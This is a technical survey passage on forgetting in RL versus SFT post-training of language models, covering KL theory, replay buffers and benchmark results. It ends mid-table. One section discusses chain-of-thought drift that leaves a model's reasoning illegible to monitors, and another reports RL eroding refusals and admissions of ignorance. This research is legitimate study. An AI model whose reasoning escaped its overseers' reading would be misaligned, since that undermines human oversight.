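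Even simple policies may not end up exactly there. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that a policy choosing between strategies without a KL penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. In the example, the model samples B twice as often as C and so reinforces it more, until B takes all the probability. The distance is then $\log(1/0.30)$, or 1.20. This is still closer than always answering C, but the model has lost a correct answer it used to give. A tiny KL penalty would restore the two-to-one split between B and C.

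The theorem also concerns minimising KL(new‖base), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(base‖new). The latter is infinite for every policy that is always correct here, because the base model gives wrong answers 55% of the time and the new one never does. If a little probability stays on the wrong answers, both directions rank the policies in the same order. With 1% split between A and D in their old proportions, KL(base‖new) is 1.85 when B and C keep their ratio, and 2.94 when C has 98% and B has 1%. The theorem can therefore still help explain the empirical law, but the law doesn't follow from it.

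It also doesn't explain why a model that moves far from its starting point on the new task should get worse at old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. Their only clue comes from the toy task, where training steps with a larger KL change tended to point more directly towards higher loss on the clothing pictures.

### How fresh the answers must be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on more models, using Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion, all already trained to follow instructions. The target tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), exam questions (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the others, on competition mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. For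 SFT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers, and the researchers again kept only the correct ones.

The table shows the gain on the target task, followed by the average drop on the other tests, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
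| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On MMLU and Countdown, GRPO caused almost no forgetting, and in most cases it also learned more than SFT. The gap was wider on a chat benchmark, where SFT on Countdown cut the Llama 8B model's win rate from 41.6% to 0.0%, while RL on the same puzzle left it at 42.0%. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

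In their most informative runs, called "Self-SFT", Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them for two epochs. These models forgot a lot. After Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on the other tests, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same target score.

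This appears to conflict with the theory behind *RL's Razor*. Self-SFT should forget very little, because keeping the initial model's correct answers is the same procedure that produced the ideal two-to-one split above. A likely explanation is that five samples represent a distribution over long answers very poorly, so a model trained on them repeatedly learns those particular answers instead of the distribution. The measured distance from the base model supports this explanation, since it was 39.3 for Self-SFT and 4.1 for GRPO. The problem hardly arises in ParityMNIST, which has only ten possible labels.

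Chen and colleagues next generated new answers with the current model at the start of each epoch. In Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this "Iterative-SFT" matched or beat the target accuracy of ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU, with mild or no forgetting. SFT on answers collected during an RL run also worked fairly well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than RL itself. The answers therefore don't have to come from the latest version of the model, which helps in practice because sampling at every step takes a lot of compute.

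Their measurements also weaken the case for the law relating KL to forgetting. Across the two smaller models, all methods and all tasks, the correlation between KL(base‖new) and forgetting was only 0.52. Training Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown with GRPO produced a KL of 70.6 and no loss on the other tests, whereas training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU with Self-SFT produced a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points. KL values may not be comparable across tasks, perhaps because some tasks need longer answers. Within each task, GRPO always had the smallest KL and the least forgetting, but KL did not reliably predict which of the two kinds of SFT would forget more.

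### The rival explanation: smaller updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found the same advantage but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text, on seven visual question-answering tasks in turn. By the end, SFT had left accuracy an average of 10.4 points below each task's best score, and GRPO only 2.3 points below. SFT also cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%. (RL does forget on some other task sequences.)

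The KL penalty was not the main cause of the reduced forgetting. Average accuracy on the seven tasks was 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it, though training without it became unstable and needed restarts. Making the model write out its reasoning also made little difference.

Lai and colleagues instead attribute the reduced forgetting to how RL scales its updates. GRPO makes no update when all the rollouts for a prompt score the same, so prompts from which the model has nothing to learn, or can't yet learn, don't change the weights. SFT, by contrast, pushes the model towards the example answer every time. They describe RL's scaling as an implicit form of regularisation, and in their final version they call the explanation empirically motivated, not proven.

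The main evidence against it is the REINFORCE runs by Chen and colleagues, which multiplied each answer's gradient by its raw reward, without GRPO's comparison between rollouts. REINFORCE often learned less than GRPO, which by itself could limit forgetting. But when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on Countdown, REINFORCE gained 11.9 points, slightly more than SFT's 10.4, and the other scores did not fall, whereas they fell by 29.2 points after SFT.

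This rules out GRPO's particular formula as the explanation, but not the broader idea. For any policy, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

If all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the expected REINFORCE update is therefore also zero. SFT on a fixed answer does not have this property. So the two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests, because the average update is zero in this case as a result of sampling from the current model.

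The experiments by Lai and colleagues probably also exaggerate RL's advantage. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RL, and higher rates usually cause more forgetting. GRPO learned less than SFT on some tasks, reaching 41.3% on questions about medical images where SFT reached 62.2%. ReMax, another RL algorithm in the same study, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro under one of the two prompt styles.

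### A model with two behaviours

The standard intuition about KL divergence suggests that RL should forget more than SFT. SFT minimises a forward KL, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to answers that are likely under the target distribution. RL with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL, which hardly penalises this.

Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves, one for the old behaviour and another for the new. When the model was a single curve, forward KL forgot slightly less, which matches the intuition. By the time each method had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new behaviour, forward KL had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour and reverse KL had lost 0.70. When the model had two curves, forward KL still lost 0.12, but reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new behaviour and left the curve for the old behaviour almost unchanged. Reverse KL also began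 to forget when the new behaviour was far from the spare curve.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Let $w$ be the probability that the model gives to its old behaviour:

$$q_w = w\, p_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\, p_{\text{new}}$$

In the simplest case, no answer belongs to both behaviours, and the model already knows each one perfectly. Training can change only $w$. SFT on new data alone then has the loss

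$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_w) = -\ln(1-w)$$

The loss is 0.69 at $w = 0.5$, 0.11 at $w = 0.1$ and zero at $w = 0$. Training therefore pushes $w$ towards zero, and the model loses a behaviour it could perform perfectly, only because the data contain no examples of it.

For RL, they use the reverse KL to a target that mixes old and new behaviour. With equal shares, the loss is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q_w \,\|\, p_{\text{target}}) = w \ln\frac{w}{0.5} + (1-w)\ln\frac{1-w}{0.5}$$

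This is zero at $w = 0.5$ and rises to 0.37 at $w = 0.1$ and 0.69 at $w = 0$, so training keeps half of the old behaviour.

Training could also distort the old behaviour itself. When both behaviours are bell curves of the same shape, with centres $\delta$ standard deviations apart, the pull on an old curve that is already correct depends on how often old answers are misclassified as new ones. If the two behaviours are equally common, this happens at most $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\delta^2/8}$ of the time, or about 7% at $\delta = 4$ and 0.6% at $\delta = 6$. RL should therefore disturb old behaviour less when the new task is very different from it.

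However, the comparison is slightly unfair to SFT, because the RL target already contains the old behaviour. With the same half-and-half target, forward KL is also lowest at $w = 0.5$. With a target that contains only new behaviour, reverse KL is infinite unless $w$ is zero. So in this simplest case, what survives depends on the target rather than on the direction of the KL.

Plain RL doesn't guarantee such a target. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy's probability for each answer is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model shows the old behaviour 90% of the time on some prompt and the new behaviour 10%, and that the new behaviour earns 1 and the old one earns 0. At β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used, the new behaviour's probability grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, or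 about 485 million, relative to the old, whose share falls to about two in a hundred million. This may be the right outcome on that prompt. But in real training, old and new abilities mostly belong to different prompts, and the two-behaviour model doesn't include prompts.

The paper's results on replay are probably more useful. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data shows the old behaviour, the best $w$ is $\lambda$, so 5% replay preserves a 5% share for the old behaviour. Mixing old behaviour into the model's output without adding it to the data doesn't help, because the trainable part still loses it.

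Replay plays a different role in RL, where the target already fixes the best $w$. A batch may still contain no old answers, and the update then reflects only new behaviour. At $w = 0.01$, a batch of 64 samples has no old answers 53% of the time. Replacing 5% of the samples with replayed ones reduces this to about 2%. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan reweight the samples to keep the average update the same, and at 5% replay no weight exceeds 1.05.

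They also apply the model to self-distillation, in which a language model given a demonstration teaches a copy that wasn't given it. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives limits on self-distillation by assuming that forgetting follows the forward KL.

### Strategies that carry over to other tasks

Cheng and colleagues' October 2026 theory includes prompts, and it allows for cases where SFT does better than RL. They treat a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Training on one set of problems changes which strategies the model chooses on other prompts, to the extent that it represents those prompts and the training problems similarly. As the KL penalty approaches zero, RL keeps all the strategies that work most broadly across the training problems, in the same relative proportions as in the base model. SFT keeps only the strategies that the example answers demonstrate.

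Suppose that on an unrelated question the base model derives a formula 50% of the time, checks every case 30% of the time and eliminates options 20% of the time. Only checking cases and eliminating options work on this question, so the model succeeds 50% of the time if it carries them out correctly. After RL on problems that favour formulas and checking cases, the model uses those two strategies 62.5% and 37.5% of the time, and its success rate falls to 37.5%. SFT reduces the success rate to zero if the training examples only derive formulas, but raises it to 100% if they only check cases. SFT is therefore riskier, and its result depends on whether the teacher's strategies happen to suit the other tasks.

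Cheng and colleagues found one such case when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics. The base model scored 42.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score rose to 47.3% with RL on mathematics, to 49.7% with RL on mathematics and code, and to 56.1% with SFT on mathematics solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. SFT on the same solutions lowered the score of Gemma-3-12B-IT from 38.1% to 32.8%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the solutions suited the Qwen model better because they came from a model in the same family.

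The Qwen SFT model did badly on many other tests. Its instruction-following score fell from 66.2% to 22.0%, compared with a fall to 59.6% after RL on mathematics. Its tool-use score fell from 30.9% to 4.1%, compared with 22.7% after RL. The comparison doesn't control for how much each model learned, since SFT raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 14.3% to 63.0%, while RL raised it only to 33.1%. SFT also used a learning rate 50 times as high.

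Some of the apparent forgetting is probably a change in answer format rather than lost knowledge. After SFT, both models scored 0.0% on a test that requires a yes-or-no judgement on whether an answer contains false information. Guessing would score higher, so the models had most likely stopped giving answers in a form the test could score.

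## Where reinforcement learning still erases abilities

RL can cause serious forgetting too, especially when a model learns several unfamiliar tasks in a row or when the reward discourages a behavior it learned earlier. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about sequences of tasks.

### Five unfamiliar tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier tests made RL look safer than it is. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on datasets two to seven years older than the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar questions, which would make those abilities easier to keep. Another study based its conclusions on a single jigsaw task.

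Their own benchmark, MRCL, uses datasets released between May and October 2025. They chose tasks on which Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text, scored low before training and gave the correct answers a fairly low probability. The model learns to answer medical questions, find the shortest path through a grid, solve geometry problems, assemble picture puzzles and read financial charts, in that order, without ever returning to an earlier task.

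The table shows average accuracy on the five tasks, measured right after the model learned each task and again at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates at the level of whole answers instead of single tokens.

| Model and method | Right after learning (%) | End of sequence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, SFT | 57.5 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 |
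| Qwen3-VL-2B, GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SFT | 62.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | 66.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSPO | 69.4 | 55.6 |

Models trained with RL forgot less than those trained with SFT at every size, but they still forgot a lot. These averages understate the loss because they include financial charts, the last task trained, which no later training could disturb. On the other four tasks, the 4B model lost an average of 13.6 points with GRPO, 17.7 with GSPO and 28.1 with SFT.

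More than half of that loss came from navigation. The next table follows the 4B model's navigation accuracy through the rest of the sequence.

| Method | After navigation (%) | After geometry (%) | After puzzles (%) | After charts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 52.8 | 14.9 | 5.7 |
| GRPO | 46.1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 15.3 |
| GSPO | 85.9 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 43.2 |

The untrained model scored 20.8% with the same reasoning prompt, so the GRPO model ended up worse at navigation than before it was trained on it. Geometry training alone caused the entire drop. The small recovery during chart training, which included no navigation, suggests that the model had suppressed some of the ability without losing it.

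Navigation may also exaggerate the loss, because an answer is marked correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes an eight-step path 66% of the time. If its accuracy per step falls to 85%, it completes the path only 27% of the time.

The models also lost abilities they had before the sequence. On 11 outside benchmarks, the 4B base model averaged 59.5%, compared with 53.1% after GRPO, 50.9% after GSPO and 44.9% after SFT. GRPO raised the model's score on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images, from 56.9% to 65.1%, but lowered its score on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, from 68.2% to 47.6%.

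The comparison with SFT is somewhat unfair because the SFT models were trained on answers alone, with instructions not to reason, while the RL models reasoned before answering. This probably explains part of SFT's poor results on the outside tests, especially in mathematics.

### Why closeness on the new task may not help

Luo, Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward a model can lose on an old task. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the model right after it learned that task, $\pi$ the model after further training, and $R_{\text{old}}$ the average reward on the old task. Then

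$$\big|R_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) - R_{\text{old}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\;\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)}$$

$B$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens. $\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average forward KL per token, measured on the old model's answers to old-task prompts.

The proof has three steps. The average reward can change by at most $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL between whole answers. That KL is the sum of the KLs at each token, or $H$ times their average.

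With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a KL of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 0.01 per token, the limit is 100 points, which is the largest loss possible. The experiments allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens, so the 10-point limit would require a KL of about 0.00001 per token. A large KL does not prove forgetting, since the model may only have changed its wording.

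The bound is more useful for showing which prompts to measure KL on. GRPO's usual KL penalty covers only the prompts of the new task. Suppose geometry training produces a KL divergence of 0.00001 per token on geometry prompts and 0.01 on navigation prompts. The penalty includes only the first number, but forgetting depends on the second. If a tenth of the new prompts resembled navigation, the average would rise to about 0.001, and the penalty would start to limit the change. KL on the new task is therefore a usable proxy for KL on the old one only if the two sets of prompts are similar.

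This may explain why KL predicted forgetting well when Shenfeld and colleagues compared runs on the same new task, but less well across the different tasks that Chen and colleagues used.

In experiments by Luo, Wang and colleagues, models forgot less with GRPO's KL penalty, although they write that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting. With it, scores fell by 6.5 points from right after learning to the end for both the 2B and 4B models, compared with 11.6 and 10.9 points without it. The 4B model learned almost as much with the penalty as it did without it, and finished 3.7 points higher. The 2B model learned much less, especially in navigation, and finished 2.0 points lower. They did not test the penalty on the 8B model. They also write that *RL's Razor* credits KL regularisation for RL's advantage, although that study used no KL penalty.

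### Style and meaning

RL's protection also depends on what the reward ignores. The classifier in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* shows how a preference for one style can produce a wrong answer. For a prompt with representation $x$, each possible answer $a$ gets the score

$$s_a(x) = \alpha_{\text{meaning}(a)} \cdot x + \beta_a \cdot x$$

The first term is the same for all answers that mean the same thing, and the second is the model's bias toward a particular style. The model gives the answer with the highest sum of the two terms.

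Suppose the correct answer is 4, and its meaning score is 0.3 higher than that of 5. If training on earlier examples made the model more likely to write "five" than "5", the style score on this prompt might be +0.5 for "five" and −0.5 for "5". If the style scores for "4" and "four" are both 0, the wrong answer "five" has the highest total score, 0.2 above "4" and "four".

A theorem shows that if a model has mastered the old task and has no preferred styles, SFT causes errors for a limited period, while RL with exact updates causes none because its reward ignores style. With small enough steps, SFT's errors eventually disappear. SFT and RL also don't differ in this way if the teacher has no favourite styles.

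The guarantee for RL does not hold when the data are limited. In simulations with eight tasks and 25 prompts per task, RL also caused forgetting, though less than SFT did at every learning rate. RL may cause less forgetting partly because the model learns more slowly. For the same prompt and model, RL's update to the meaning scores is SFT's update multiplied by the model's probability of answering correctly, so if the model is right 10% of the time, RL's update is a tenth the size of SFT's.

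### When reasoning stops being ordinary language

A reward that ignores wording does not push the model towards any particular style, but it does not keep the wording readable either. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study what this does to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. They define language drift as the forward KL from human language to the model, averaged over prompts:

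$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

$P_{\text{human}}$ is the unknown distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. A model's drift away from this distribution amounts to forgetting how to reason in ordinary language.

One paper proves that RL which rewards only the final answer permits unlimited drift, because a model can change its reasoning text in any way that leaves its accuracy unchanged. It also proves that drift under SFT is limited, because SFT keeps pulling the model towards a fixed set of examples. However, the proof counts any sequence of models whose reward never falls as an RL run, so it shows what the reward allows but gives little evidence about what gradient updates would do. It also leaves out any KL penalty.

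Under another theorem, any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The theorem doesn't establish this, because drift, measured by forward KL, can grow while the reasoning stays perfectly readable. The highest reward requires complete certainty about the best answer, which would make the forward KL infinite. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has a drift of 0.14, and one that is wrong once in a million times has a drift of 1.06, even if both write exactly the same reasoning.

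Sullivan and Koller reply that such a change can still alter what the reasoning means. If people usually get a task wrong, and a model writes their faulty reasoning followed by the correct answer, it is no longer using those words in the usual sense. This is a fair point about very hard tasks, but they have not tested the theorem experimentally.

Their experiments test only whether other models can follow the reasoning. They trained three base models on GSM8K with SFT and with a variant of GRPO, using five random seeds for each. They cut each piece of reasoning at ten points and asked three small chat models to guess the final answer from the part before the cut, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In another test, the guesses came from the other runs of the same model and training method. The last two rows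 of the table give the area between the RL and SFT curves. A negative number means the RL model's reasoning was harder to follow.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RL | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to chat models, RL minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility to sister runs, RL minus SFT | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

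Comparing models with similar accuracy gave much the same pattern. Sullivan and Koller attribute the Qwen exception to how much the models already knew. The base Qwen model often solved the problem and then invented new problems, so it could earn most of its extra reward just by stopping after its answer. Llama and Gemma rarely solved the problems and had to find new ways of working. This explanation agrees with *RL's Razor*, since RL can stay close to the base model only if a good solution exists close to it.

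The evidence for this is still thin because it comes from one dataset and a single exception from a different model family. The SFT models were also trained on worked solutions written for readers, so the comparison does not establish that RL made the reasoning less readable than the base model's.

Language drift matters for safety because people and the models working for them read chains of thought to catch bad intentions or predict what a model will do. Sullivan and Koller cite earlier work by Jose, who found illegible passages in the reasoning of frontier models. Removing those passages considerably reduced performance, so the models were apparently using them. In the tests with sister runs, Llama models that differed only in their random seed had more trouble following each other's reasoning after RL than after SFT, and so did Gemma models. A monitor with the same training as the model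 it watches may therefore still be unable to follow its reasoning.

### Refusals and admitting ignorance

RL can also directly remove a useful behaviour that it never rewards. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with PPO, an older RL algorithm. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as problems with a missing number.

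On one set of unanswerable math word problems, the share of "I don't know" responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% before training to 8% after it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share was 0% after training. The share also fell on unanswerable factual questions, to 9% for Qwen and 1% for Llama.

The reward explains this loss well. Every training problem had an answer, and a correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. Any guess with even a tiny chance of being right therefore had a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. At least within mathematics, the reward directly discouraged admitting ignorance, so the loss did not depend on a side effect of shared weights.

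Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. If a model cannot distinguish the two kinds, a guess with chance $p$ of solving an answerable problem now earns an average reward of $0.9p$, and answering "I don't know" earns 0.1. Guessing earns more only if $p$ is above about 11%. With this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 90% to 85%. The mixture worked for three of the four models, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed about 30% unanswerable problems.

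However, the repaired models may decline to answer too often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but the only answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so the tests don't show whether it also started to decline ordinary factual questions that it could answer.

Evidence on harmful requests is more reassuring. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 1,418 harmful or sensitive prompts to six Qwen2.5 models trained with RL on mathematics or code, and to their starting models. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3 percentage points after RL. It rose by 25 points for two 32B models trained with SFT on reasoning examples. Other groups had trained those two models on different data, so this is not a controlled comparison of RL and SFT.

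The average also hides some losses. Two of the RL runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts in BeaverTails, the largest test set, and so had little safety to lose. Their rates fell to 52.6% and 38.0%. The three runs that started from chat models, which had much lower rates, all moved the other way on the same test:

| Starting model and RL task | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
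|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |

Only the 32B model's increase is clearly larger than sampling error. It is small compared with the increases to 27.5% and 50.3% in the two SFT models, but the 32B model was the safest starting model in the study, and narrow RL raised its rate by more than half.

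Cho and colleagues also give a proof that RL with a KL penalty leaves safety unchanged if success on the task and safety are statistically independent. The proof finds the best policy for each prompt separately. On a harmful prompt that earns no reward, that policy is the reference model. But a mathematics run never samples harmful prompts, and the proof leaves out how the run's updates change the model's responses to those prompts through shared weights.

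RL can also make refusals more common if the reward encourages caution. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that training for beneficial traits increased refusals on a set of alignment tests, including a rise of 33 percentage points on tests about emotional reliance. The change in refusals therefore depends on what the run rewards, and a run rewarded only for correct mathematics gives no reward for refusing.

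### When to expect forgetting

An ability is most at risk when the reward discourages it. Training can then remove the ability even if the task is familiar, though mixing in a few examples that reward it may be enough to keep it. When the reward neither encourages nor discourages the ability, the risk depends more on how much the model has to change. The risk should be low if the model already solves the task fairly often, and higher if it has to find new strategies or learn several unrelated tasks without returning to the old ones.

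The learning rate may matter as much as the tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues trained their RL models at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, five times the rate Lai and colleagues used when they found little forgetting. The MRCL results could therefore come from unfamiliar tasks, larger updates or both. Running MRCL at the lower rate, with enough steps to reach the same accuracy on each new task, would help separate the two causes.

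## Forgetting within a single reinforcement learning run

A model can forget during an RL run even if the prompts never change. The model generates the answers it trains on, and its success rates determine which prompts lead to an update, so the effective training data keep shifting. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, call this forgetting endogenous because the training process causes the shift.

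### How the policy changes its own training data

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. With eight rollouts, a problem that the model solves half the time produces both right and wrong answers 99% of the time. This falls to 15% for a problem it solves 98% of the time, and to 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. As the model improves, its updates come from a different and usually harder set of problems.

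A problem that the model solves in every rollout produces no updates, but updates from other problems still change the weights the model uses to solve it. If the model starts making mistakes on it, the problem produces updates again and RL can restore performance, so performance may swing up and down. Rarely solved problems are at greater risk. If other updates lower the chance of success on one problem from 1% to 0.01%, eight rollouts will include a correct answer only about once in 1,250 visits. RL can reinforce only answers that the model samples, so the model may never regain the ability.

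*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of forgetting in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. In 1,275 checks on problems that the model had earlier solved in every rollout, it failed at least one rollout 269 times (21%). Part of this is chance. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets eight out of eight 66% of the time, and it would then miss at least one of the next eight 34% of the time even if it had not changed. A second experiment is more convincing. It started from one checkpoint and brought mastered problems back into training either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the fewer problems the model still solved in all 16 attempts, compared with immediate review.

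### Separating gains from losses

Average accuracy hides these losses whenever gains elsewhere are larger. Shen and colleagues therefore split the change in accuracy into two parts. Let $m(x,t)$ be the model's chance of solving problem $x$ at checkpoint $t$, and $m^\star(x,t)$ its best chance at any checkpoint so far. Attained gain compares the best with the start, and unrecovered loss compares the best with the present:

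$$\text{Gain}(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[m^\star(x,t) - m(x,0)\big] \qquad \text{Loss}(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[m^\star(x,t) - m(x,t)\big]$$

Gain minus loss is the net change in pass@1. Suppose the chance of solving one problem goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and then to 0.5, while the chance of solving another falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The first problem has a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 0.3, and the second has no gain and a loss of 0.1. On average the gain is 0.3 and the loss is 0.2, so pass@1 rises by 0.1.

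The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, which makes forgetting look larger than it is. To reduce this bias, Shen and colleagues choose the best checkpoint using half of the sampled answers and score it using the other half.

### The same answers in a different order

To test whether the shifting data cause forgetting, Shen and colleagues replaced RL with SFT. They saved all the answers with a positive advantage from a GRPO run, then trained two copies of the original model on them for one pass. The only difference was that one copy saw the answers in the order the RL run had produced them, and the other saw them shuffled.

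For Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics, training in the original order led to an unrecovered loss of 7.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the shuffled order. Shuffling raised pass@64 from 51.9% to 59.4% and pass@1 from 23.2% to 26.0%. Across six combinations of model and task, with models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, shuffling reduced the loss in all six and raised pass@64 in five. The original order had a higher attained gain in all six, but in four of them the extra forgetting outweighed it.

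Shen and colleagues tested whether forgetting in GRPO arises only because mastered problems drop out of training. They repeated the experiment with the answers from all-correct groups included, and the gap remained. So a shift in the kinds of answers, or in how often each problem appears, must also contribute, though the experiment doesn't separate the two. Because the experiment leaves out the negative examples that RL uses, it shows that the order of the data can cause forgetting, but not how much of the forgetting in a real RL run comes from that order.

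### Replaying successful answers

An RL run can't shuffle in answers that it has not produced yet, but it can return to old ones. Shen and colleagues keep a buffer of correct answers and add a second term to the RL loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{buffer}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the stored answer in tokens and $\lambda$ is the weight of replay, set to 0.1. The added term is an ordinary SFT loss on the stored answers, so it becomes large if the model comes to assign very low probability to a solution it once found.

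Each training step works as follows:

1. The current model produces a group of rollouts for each new prompt. The software scores them and records the share that were correct, $\tilde{p}(x)$.
2. The software draws prompts from the buffer with probability proportional to $(1-\tilde{p}(x))\,c(x)$, then picks one of each prompt's stored correct answers at random.
3. One update combines the RL loss on the new rollouts with the likelihood term on the stored answers.
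4. The new correct answers go into the buffer.

The factor $1-\tilde{p}(x)$ gives priority to problems that the model rarely solves. A problem last solved in one of eight rollouts has a priority of 0.875, seven times that of a problem solved in seven of eight. Because $\tilde{p}(x)$ is updated only when the problem comes up again in normal training, the same problem could be replayed over and over. The cooldown factor $c(x)$ prevents this by dropping to 0 when a problem is replayed and climbing back to 1 over one epoch. A quarter of an epoch after replay, the problem solved in one of eight rollouts has a priority of 0.875 × 0.25, or about 0.22.

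The table gives pass@1 and pass@64 on held-out problems for the base model, standard RL and RL with replay, in that order. It also gives unrecovered loss for standard RL and RL with replay. The model must work out who is lying in Knights and Knaves puzzles, and which digit each letter of an addition stands for in Cryptarithm puzzles.

| Task and model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Unrecovered loss (points) |
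|---|---|---|---|
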